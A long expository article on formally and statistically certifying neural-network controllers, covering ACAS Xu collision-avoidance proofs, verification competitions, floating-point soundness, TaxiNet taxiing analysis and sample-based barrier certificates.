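*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification tool of the same name and tested it on these networks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which case applies at each neuron, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how Reluplex delays choosing between the two cases, which let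 it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

One of the properties tested is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range, which no amount of testing could do. Checks of the ten properties in the standard set originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 pairs of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 pairs and fails in 47.

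When a property fails, it is useful to know how often. The method in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) took less than an hour to compute lower and upper bounds on the violation rate of three ACAS Xu networks that were less than 0.7 percentage points apart. Those bounds are certain if all inputs are equally likely. A sampling method gave an upper bound for the same networks with 99.9% confidence. Researchers have therefore applied proofs, probability bounds and statistical guarantees to ACAS Xu.

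None of this shows that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single output at a single moment. An advised turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input to the networks.

### Searching backwards from every collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the closed loop is safe. They define a collision as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, too far for the system to be active. The aircraft carrying the system flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second (ft/s), and the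 intruder flies at up to 1,200 ft/s.

Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

The method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks. The networks then receive a finite number of different inputs, and a computer can simply run them on each one.
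2. Divide all collision states into cells. The first grid had 4 cells for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. With 5 possible last advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 cells.
3. For each cell, calculate every state from which the last advisory would have led there one second later.
4. Run the networks on the grid points among those states, and keep only the states in which the system really would have issued that advisory.
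5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, going back one second each time. If the search reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, a valid encounter can end in that collision. If no states are left, nothing can lead to it.

If no cell can be reached from a valid start, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either with a proof that a rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one.

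It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one example, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder catching up from behind when an advisory turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision.

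Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 ft/s, the search covered 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It found no way to reach any of them, which proves that the rounded system is safe at those speeds. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, collisions reappeared, including one in the original system at 964.1 ft/s. Few unmanned aircraft fly at the speeds the proof covers, since 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises.

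### What a simulation would have concluded

Bak and Tran compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. Each batch contained 1.5 million encounters, with starting angles and speeds drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, and 100 in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and the vertical gap was shrinking. The last two columns below are derived from their averages.

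| Setting | Average collisions per batch | Failure rate per encounter | Chance that a batch shows no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 17.07 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Vertical separation closing | 0.07 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 93% |

In the same-altitude setting, any batch would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The second setting produced only seven collisions in 150 million simulations, so a certifier who ran one batch of 1.5 million would most likely have seen none. That result would support the claim that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. The claim is true, since the actual rate in these simulations is about 40 times lower, but the system can still steer an aircraft into a collision with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. A certifier would need about 64 million simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case.

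The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In the second setting, the backward search found the collision at 964.1 ft/s, but the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 343 ft/s in a simulated collision. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that 500 ft/s was safe.

These failure rates apply only to encounters drawn evenly from the operating range, and real traffic is not distributed that way. In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the aircraft's speed averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder's 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the figures are clear.) Speeds below 200 ft/s make up one-eleventh of the simulated range. If nearly all the collisions happened at those speeds, an aircraft that always flew that slowly would have a failure rate about eleven times higher, or roughly 10⁻⁴.

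### When a proof assures less than a statistic

An earlier evaluation of the compressed networks also simulated 1.5 million encounters, but made them more realistic by drawing them from a statistical model of how aircraft actually manoeuvre and including errors in sensing and control. Bak and Tran report that the probability of a collision in that evaluation was about 10⁻⁴, about nine times the rate in their own simulations at the same altitude. The two sets of encounters differed too much to attribute the increase to the sensing and control errors alone.

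If the system allows a collision even under ideal conditions, better sensors or faster responses could not have prevented it, so the collision is strong evidence against the system. Proving the system safe under those conditions is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

We can put a number on this. Let a be the share of real encounters that satisfy every assumption of a proof. The proof rules out failures in those encounters and places no limit on failures in the rest, so on its own it shows only that

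failure rate ≤ 1 − a.

If the assumptions hold in 99% of encounters, the bound is 0.01, which is 100 times weaker than a statistical bound of 10⁻⁴. To match the statistical bound, the assumptions would have to hold in 99.99% of encounters. The assumption of perfect sensors, taken literally, never holds, so a is zero and the proof gives no bound. A useful proof has to allow for some sensor error, delay and manoeuvring by the intruder.

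Allowing for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay makes the proof take more computation. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that can include all three. It took 227 hours of processor time on a simplified system with smaller networks and only one speed for each aircraft. Under ideal assumptions and at the same two speeds, their own method checked the larger networks in 60.6 seconds, using about two hours of processor time across the whole machine.

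The statistic has a similar weakness because it also describes a model. A rate of 10⁻⁴ in 1.5 million encounters means about 150 collisions, enough to estimate the simulated rate to within about 16%. A larger source of doubt is that the simulated encounters may not resemble real ones. Still, the simulation includes turning intruders and noisy sensors, and if those cause most real collisions, it is better evidence of safety in service than a proof that leaves them out. The proof is better evidence when its assumptions nearly always hold and the remaining failures are too rare for sampling to find.

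The two methods also differ in how well they help engineers find the cause of a collision. A collision in a noisy simulation may be due to the noise or to the networks, whereas one under ideal conditions must come from the system itself. The example with the angle jump even suggests what to repair. Evaluators often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them, but a system can reduce the total and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, as in the case of the intruder approaching from behind.

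### How large a network today's tools can verify

Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. But tools can now prove narrow properties of networks with far more than the 10,000 hidden neurons that Bensalem and colleagues gave as a limit in 2023. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property is a case of local robustness. Some allow changes to a single pixel of a photograph, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

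α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Second place went to Vibecheck, a tool that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers.

Size is no longer the best guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, image networks with more complicated internal operations, have at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 problems about them. Another tool reported proofs for all 200. The competition can hardly check that result, because the organisers of this test set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always returned "proved" would also score well. For a set of traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any property, and the best result was 36 counterexamples in 45 problems.

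### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary between machines and even between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a bound that is correct in exact arithmetic need not hold when the network runs in floating point. They built networks that behave differently on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

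This can also happen without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a standard function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Tools that model the rounding exist, but they do not scale well to large networks. *TAO* (2025) also notes that proofs that assume exact arithmetic can certify networks that fail when run in floating point.

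Rounding has affected the competition as well. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once allowing a discrepancy of one millionth. The looser rule accepted more counterexamples and so contradicted more proofs, raising the number of incorrect answers from 7 to 58, excluding one tool whose "proved" verdicts rest on sampling. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it holds exactly in a fixed reference environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on that environment.

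In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding should matter only when two outputs are almost equal. A proof that leaves a margin larger than the rounding error would still hold. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem because they run the networks instead of reasoning about them, but their results apply to the aircraft only if its computer gives the same answers as theirs.

Verification tools also have bugs. In 2026, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and a new tool with a faulty output routine did so 955 times. A deterministic guarantee has no δ in its formula, but there is still some chance that the tool is wrong, and certificates rarely state it. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

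### What the proof cost

Bak and Tran obtained their proof by restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, which covers 200 ft/s of the 1,100 ft/s range for which the designers trained the networks. An operator could rely on the proof only while the aircraft's speed stayed within those limits.

The proof also applies to a modified system, in which the networks receive positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds rounded to 50 ft/s. The original networks receive exact values and remain unproved even at the permitted speeds. To rely on the proof, an operator would have to install the rounding step, which usually makes a controller slightly worse. Bak and Tran point out that the rounding makes the system behave like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace.

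Christensen and colleagues pair a network with a small table of corrections. They compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the original table's advisory wherever the two disagree, so the combined system matches the original at every point. The networks in their best designs already matched it on at least 97% of the points. For a simplified horizontal system, the combined system takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the full table. However, the operational tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they tested, and the guarantee does not cover situations between grid points. It also shows only that the system agrees with the original table, so any collision that table allows would remain possible.

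The last limitation is simplified physics. Besides assuming ideal sensors and turns, Bak and Tran check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes a different approach to vertical collision avoidance, building on an existing proof of which manoeuvres are safe so that the verification tool does not have to analyse the aircraft's motion together with the network. The resulting guarantee has no time limit, but it depends on that earlier proof and its assumptions about how aircraft move.

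## An aircraft that taxis by camera: from errors in one component to the safety of the whole system

TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, receives a photograph as input, whereas a collision-avoidance network receives five numbers. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the runway or taxiway ahead. From the photograph, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

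Wrong estimates are dangerous because they can make the aircraft leave the taxiway, which may take several in a row. Tests of the network measure its error rate per image, but a certifier needs the failure rate of the whole closed loop.

### Why nobody can write down the set of runway images

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of the system in a flight simulator. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction, then let the system steer for 30 seconds. To succeed, it had to bring the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and keep it there. It succeeded in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely.

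Boeing had not told the testers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the causes themselves. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off where a second runway crosses the first and hides the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations disappeared when the testers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the system passed every test it had failed, so the network had caused all the failures.

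Anyone writing a complete description of runway images would have had to include that shadow before knowing it mattered. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the retrained network still could not handle the crossing.

Engineers who want a proof therefore need a model of the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small network to generate the image for a given position and lighting, and verify the controller together with it. In an emergency-braking task with colour images, they determined, for over 80% of the starting states, whether the system is safe. For taxiing, they measured only how closely the generated images match the simulator's. They acknowledge that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that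 the camera model is accurate.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling images altogether. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its headings into three ranges: left, straight and right.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing for which the true position and heading are known, and count how often it reads each true state as each possible state.
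3. Turn the counts into frequencies. The resulting table replaces both the camera and the network.
4. Combine the table with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. This gives a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state.
5. Use a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in such a chain, to find the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

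The counts for heading are as follows.

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 images, a frequency of 0.675. It read the heading as left with frequency 0.304 and as right with 0.021. These three frequencies make up one row of the table. The table's size depends on the number of bands and ranges, not on the size of the network, so the method would work equally well for a network a thousand times larger.

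We can follow the chain by hand for a few steps using the published frequencies and rules. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. Combining the possible readings of position and heading, we find that the controller steers straight with probability 0.61, right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. The most common mistake is to read a straight heading as a left one, which makes the controller steer right.

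After a needless right turn, the aircraft is one band to the right and pointing right. The controller goes straight on the next step instead of correcting this, with probability 0.199. In the outermost band it goes straight again with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The whole sequence, including the first turn, has probability 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.009. The corresponding path to the left adds less than 0.0001, so the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway in its first three moves is about 0.9%. The model checker adds up all such paths over much longer periods. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that checking 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

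### Where the second layer of probability enters

The frequencies in the table are estimates from a finite set of images, so the result is not yet a probabilistic guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that such estimates can be off by an arbitrary amount, and therefore use FACT, a tool that computes an interval for the probability of failure from the counts and a confidence parameter δ. The upper end of the interval, ε, gives a chance constraint: with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of leaving the taxiway within the chosen number of steps is at most ε. This bound applies to a whole stretch of taxiing, not a single image.

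Some of these estimates rest on less data than others. The 95% interval for the 0.675 above runs from about 0.664 to 0.686. The leftmost band, where the aircraft is close to the edge, has only 398 images, of which TaxiNet classified 101 correctly. Its interval runs from 0.21 to 0.30, which is about four times as wide.

These intervals are much harder to compute with than single numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not analyse more than 4 steps within a two-hour limit, and even for 4 steps they had to leave out every misreading that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook the leftmost band for a position right of the centreline, so the probability of this mistake in the model is zero. But zero occurrences in 398 images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any frequency up to about 0.75%. If TaxiNet did make this mistake while the aircraft was pointing straight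 ahead, the controller would most likely turn left and take the aircraft off the taxiway in one step.

Păsăreanu and colleagues found that leaving out unseen misreadings made very little difference. But they could test this only for the heading limit and a horizon of 3, which is too short for an aircraft starting on the centreline to leave the taxiway in their model.

As in the earlier cases, the confidence level covers only sampling error, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent and representative of operation. Asked about unrepresentative data in a talk on the same work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu says that the analysis is average-case and that the system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a sensible minimum, but a certifier can't use it to determine the risk in specific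 conditions, such as a clear afternoon with a moving shadow.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard, a monitor of the kind described earlier. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied large errors, and the guard rejected new images that produced those patterns. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The network's position estimates were correct for 62.4% of all images and 65.8% of those that passed, and its heading estimates for 70.0% and 76.0%.

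According to the published counts, the guard rejected about a third of the images with a wrong heading and 11% of those with a correct one. The error rate is therefore modestly lower among accepted images. This has a larger effect on the whole system because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several mistakes. When the three-move calculation is repeated with the frequencies for accepted images, the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.9% to 0.4%.

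When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, each time the system needs an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues find that the system almost never gives up. But a picture taken a moment later has the same shadow and light, so after one rejection the next images will probably be rejected too.

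### How error bounds and confidence parameters add up

Suppose a system has k components, and component i has a failure rate of at most εᵢ with confidence 1 − δᵢ. As with the boxes of a monitor, the δᵢ add up. If all the bounds are true, the probability that at least one component fails on a given occasion is at most the sum of the εᵢ. So if the system fails only when a component fails,

P( system failure rate ≤ ε₁ + … + εₖ ) ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₖ).

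This holds whether or not the failures are independent. For example, five components certified at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 give a system failure rate of at most 0.005, but with only 75% confidence. Restoring 95% confidence requires δ = 0.01 for each component, which raises the number of failure-free tests per component from 2,995 to 4,603.

The same addition applies to the entries of a table. TaxiNet's table has 25 frequencies for position and 9 for heading. If a certifier wants 95% confidence that all 34 intervals are correct at once, each interval needs a δ of about 0.0015, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) takes this approach and uses the intervals to block any steering command that might be unsafe. Its full method works for smaller models but not for the largest ones tested.

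The two parameters behave differently over time. The confidence parameter does not grow as the aircraft taxis, because the intervals either contain the true frequencies or they don't, and that was settled when the engineers collected the data. The error bound applies anew to every image. Suppose that a network makes an error on at most one image in 10,000, and the camera takes 10 images a second. In an hour it takes 36,000 images, so the bound allows 3.6 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

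1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻³·⁶ ≈ 0.97.

Without independence, we can only add the probabilities, and the total of 3.6 gives no useful bound because a probability is never above 1. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of an error in an hour this way would require a bound of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per image. Supporting that bound with 95% confidence would take about 10.8 million independent images without an error, roughly a thousand times as many as the TaxiNet dataset contains.

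The error rate also depends on where the aircraft is. TaxiNet identifies the correct band 84% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre but only 25% of the time when it is in the leftmost band. One error can therefore lead the aircraft into a band where further errors are more likely. A different controller would also change how much time the aircraft spends in each band, and therefore the overall error rate, even if the network and the light stayed the same.

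A table with a separate row for each state avoids this last problem. Scarbro and Mangal contrast it with conformal methods, which replace a single estimate with a set of states that should contain the true one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies such a method to a simulated taxiing task with 15 states. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the usual guarantee for these sets can fail when a new controller changes which states the aircraft visits. Neither approach protects against a change in the images unless the intervals are wide enough to cover it.

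### Errors that come in groups

The 97% figure assumes that errors occur independently. If the same average of 3.6 errors an hour came in bursts of 100, as when a shadow crosses the picture for 10 seconds, there would be only 0.036 bursts an hour, and the probability of any error in an hour would fall to about 3.5%. But an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second travels only half a metre between images, so a single wrong image will hardly move it off course. During a burst it travels 50 metres and could leave the runway. Assuming independence therefore overstates the probability of an error in a given hour and can greatly understate the danger.

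Păsăreanu and colleagues make this assumption, because their Markov chain draws a new reading from the table at every step. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much this assumption can hide. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and built a separate table for each group. The network read the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

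They then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, with probability at least 0.9, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| Light in the first and second period | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
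| Pooled images | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table for all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. Its result is about ten times the correct figure for a bright day and just over half the correct figure for darkness. The separate tables also suggest that an operator could reduce the risk by allowing the system to run only in good light. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact probabilities too seriously, because their model of the aircraft is so simple.

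They also derive a rule for several periods in a row. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's state meets a certain condition at the start of a period, the probability of failure during that period is at most ε, and the state meets the condition again at the end if the aircraft has not failed. If the condition holds at the start of the first period, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The formula has the same form as for independent errors, but the periods need not be independent, because ε limits the risk in each period given that the aircraft survived the earlier ones.

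For bright light, Watson and colleagues found such a condition with ε = 0.01, and the bound reaches 63% after 100 periods. When light and dark periods could follow each other in any order, they needed ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five periods. They note that these bounds are not tight, so the true probability may be considerably lower.

### Errors that do no harm

TaxiNet's position estimate is wrong in more than a third of all images, yet the calculated probability of failure over 40 steps in bright light is 3%. Some wrong estimates lead to the same steering command as the correct one, and the controller can recover from others on the next step. Counting every error as a system failure would therefore greatly overstate the probability of failure.

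*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and works out which of them the rest of the system can tolerate. Păsăreanu's talk gives an example from a version with three position bands and three heading ranges. When the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing right, three of the nine possible readings are safe: the correct one, the correct position with a straight heading, and the correct heading with a central position. The other six can lead to a failure.

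This result is deterministic, so a change in the light cannot invalidate it. But someone still has to show that TaxiNet never gives one of the dangerous readings, and Păsăreanu doubts that this can be proved. The alternative is to monitor the readings and stop the aircraft when they break the derived rules, which makes the aircraft available less often.

### Testing the whole loop at once

Certifiers can run the complete system many times and count the runs that fail, instead of adding up component errors. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) did this with a simulated Cessna that starts 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away from it. They wanted 99.9% confidence that the aircraft had at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the centreline after taxiing 100 metres.

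They compared two ways of choosing the number of runs. The first limits the gap between the observed and true frequencies of every possible deviation at once. For a gap of at most 0.1, it requires ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.1²), or 381 runs, which took two hours. The second, the scenario method, uses the largest deviation in the sample as the limit and requires 126 runs. In this simple case 66 would be enough, because the probability that 66 runs all miss the worst 10% of outcomes is 0.9⁶⁶, just under 0.001.

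The system did not meet the requirement, so Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues calculated what limit it could meet instead of 1 metre. The first method gave 1.9 metres and the second gave 2.25 metres. About 90% of the simulated runs ended within 1.9 metres, but the first method allows for an error of 10 percentage points, so it guarantees only 80%. The 2.25-metre limit has the full 90% guarantee.

Testing the whole loop includes any correlation between errors that the simulator reproduces, and it needs neither bands nor a table. But the result covers only one starting position, and the only disturbance was random noise added to each pixel. The simulations did not vary the clouds, shadows or time of day, which caused many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found. Requiring 99.9999% instead of 90% would also mean millions of runs, and each million would take more than seven months at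 the pace of this experiment.

### When the environment changes

All these results assume that the data match the conditions of use. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose to measure how well that assumption holds in a new place. They tested the idea on two simpler tasks instead of TaxiNet. Their guarantee has three parameters:

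- **α** is the confidence parameter for the original data, which corresponds to δ.
- **β** is the bound on the probability of failure while the model holds, which corresponds to ε.
- **γ** is the probability that the model does not hold in the new environment.

The first two come from a Markov model with intervals, built much like the one for TaxiNet. To find γ, engineers collect new data and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error frequencies lie inside the old intervals. Unlike δ, this probability is Bayesian, so it depends on a prior.

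In the first task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The original model guaranteed success with a probability of at least 0.58. In four sets of runs in the unchanged environment, the agent always succeeded, and the estimated probability that the model still held was between 0.65 and 0.78. Peper and colleagues then tested ten cases in which they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3.00 units. The agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the estimated probability that the model held fell to zero in every case.

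The method clearly detects large changes. But Peper and colleagues left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not tell whether the model still covered those environments, and a certifier would have the most trouble with these cases. The guarantee is also weak when nothing has changed. Even with the best figure, 0.78, the guaranteed success rate is only 0.78 × 0.58, or 45%, for an agent that never failed in the tests.

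The second task was to drive a simulated car up a hill using noisy images. The model guaranteed success with probability 0.9991, but that figure was for starting states where the car was already near the top and moving fast.

Wider intervals make the model more likely to cover a new environment, but they also allow worse behaviour, which weakens the bound on failure. The guarantee also depends on the grid. In a separate test of the first task, reducing the cell size from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, while the probability that the model held fell from 0.46 to 0.41. The agent was the same each time, so most of the difference comes from how crude the model was.

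There are also two problems with how the probabilities combine. First, Peper and colleagues take the median over all states to get a single γ, because states with little data would otherwise dominate. Half of the states may then have a lower probability of fitting the model than the reported γ, and the probability that all states fit can be no higher than that of the worst state. Second, the published algorithm divides α among the possible readings within each state but not among the states. In the first task, with 576 states and α = 0.05, the confidence parameters add up to 28.8, so a bound obtained by adding them gives no confidence in the model as a whole. Dividing α among the states as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and weaken the bound on failure.

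## Controllers certified from sampled data: what it takes to strengthen the guarantee

The analysis of the taxiing aircraft relied on a simple model of its motion. Engineers have no such model for many robots, because nobody has measured how the wheels slip or because a neural network steers. They can still put the robot in some state, let it run for a moment and record where it ends up, but they need a guarantee that also covers the states they never tried.

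For example, a delivery robot crossing a station hall has to avoid walls and people. The state consists of the positions and velocities of the robot and the people nearby. The barrier function B described earlier is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so if B starts below 1 and no step raises it, the robot stays safe for the whole journey. Engineers choose the general form of B and look for coefficients such that no step raises it, but if they don't know the robot's dynamics, they can check this only where they have recorded a step. We assume for now that there is no randomness, so each state always leads to the same next state.

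### Fitting a barrier to random samples

In the scenario method, engineers draw N states at random, record one step from each, and choose coefficients for which B does not rise in any of the N steps. It may still rise elsewhere. Samari and colleagues give a standard bound for this method: with confidence 1 − β, the condition fails on at most a share α of the states, provided that

α ≥ (2/N)(ln(1/β) + m).

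Here α and β correspond to ε and δ, so the result is a chance constraint. The symbol m is the number of design variables, in this case the coefficients of B. With ten coefficients, α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the sum in brackets is 23.8, and N must be at least 4,764. A less convenient exact formula lowers this minimum to about 3,260.

If the engineers had fixed the barrier before collecting the data, 1,375 samples without a violation would have been enough. The method needs more because it uses the same samples to choose the coefficients and to certify them. It also requires a convex problem, in which any weighted average of two acceptable sets of coefficients is also acceptable. At most m of the samples then determine the best coefficients, and the others serve as a test, which the barrier has passed.

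When the barrier is itself a neural network, the problem is no longer convex. For this case, Wu, Wagner and colleagues give a bound in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can fit. With the same α and β and a VC dimension of only 10, their formula requires 49,072 samples. Networks with thousands of weights usually have a far larger VC dimension.

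The bound also doesn't show where the violations are. The share α is measured under the distribution the samples were drawn from, which typically weights all states equally. The bad 1% of states could all lie beside the ticket gates, where the robot spends half its day. Because the barrier argument requires that B not rise in any step, a barrier that fails in 1% of states does not directly limit the probability that a journey ends in a collision.

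Engineers can avoid this last problem by sampling whole journeys. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) does this for three simulated vehicles that have to avoid one another. Lin and Bansal know how the vehicles move, but the state has nine variables, and exact methods become impractical above about five. A neural network therefore estimates which starting states are safe and how to steer from them. Lin and Bansal draw random starting states from this estimated safe region, simulate a complete run from each, and count the collisions.

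Lin and Bansal's method allows some collisions in the sample in exchange for a weaker bound. An earlier version, which allowed none, certified a region of volume 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing a few collisions expanded the region to 0.81 and lowered the safety level to 99.974%. The vehicles can then start from a region 45% larger, but the permitted failure rate is 26 times as high. The confidence parameter hardly matters here because they set it to 10⁻¹⁶.

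### Closing the gaps with a grid

More random samples shrink ε but never bring it to zero. To remove it, engineers need a reason to believe that the states between the samples behave like the sampled ones. A Lipschitz constant L provides one because it guarantees that a quantity differs by at most L times r between two states a distance r apart.

The relevant quantity is the change in B over one step, which must not be positive. Let μ be its largest value at any sampled state, and let ρ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample. Samari and colleagues show that the condition holds everywhere if

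μ + Lρ ≤ 0.

Suppose that B falls by at least 0.1 at every sampled state and that L is 1. Then B cannot rise anywhere, as long as every state lies within 0.1 of a sample. If the samples form a regular grid, engineers can check this distance directly, and for a system without randomness the result has neither an ε nor a δ. If the samples are random, the same argument removes ε but not δ, because an unlucky draw may leave some states too far from any sample without anyone noticing.

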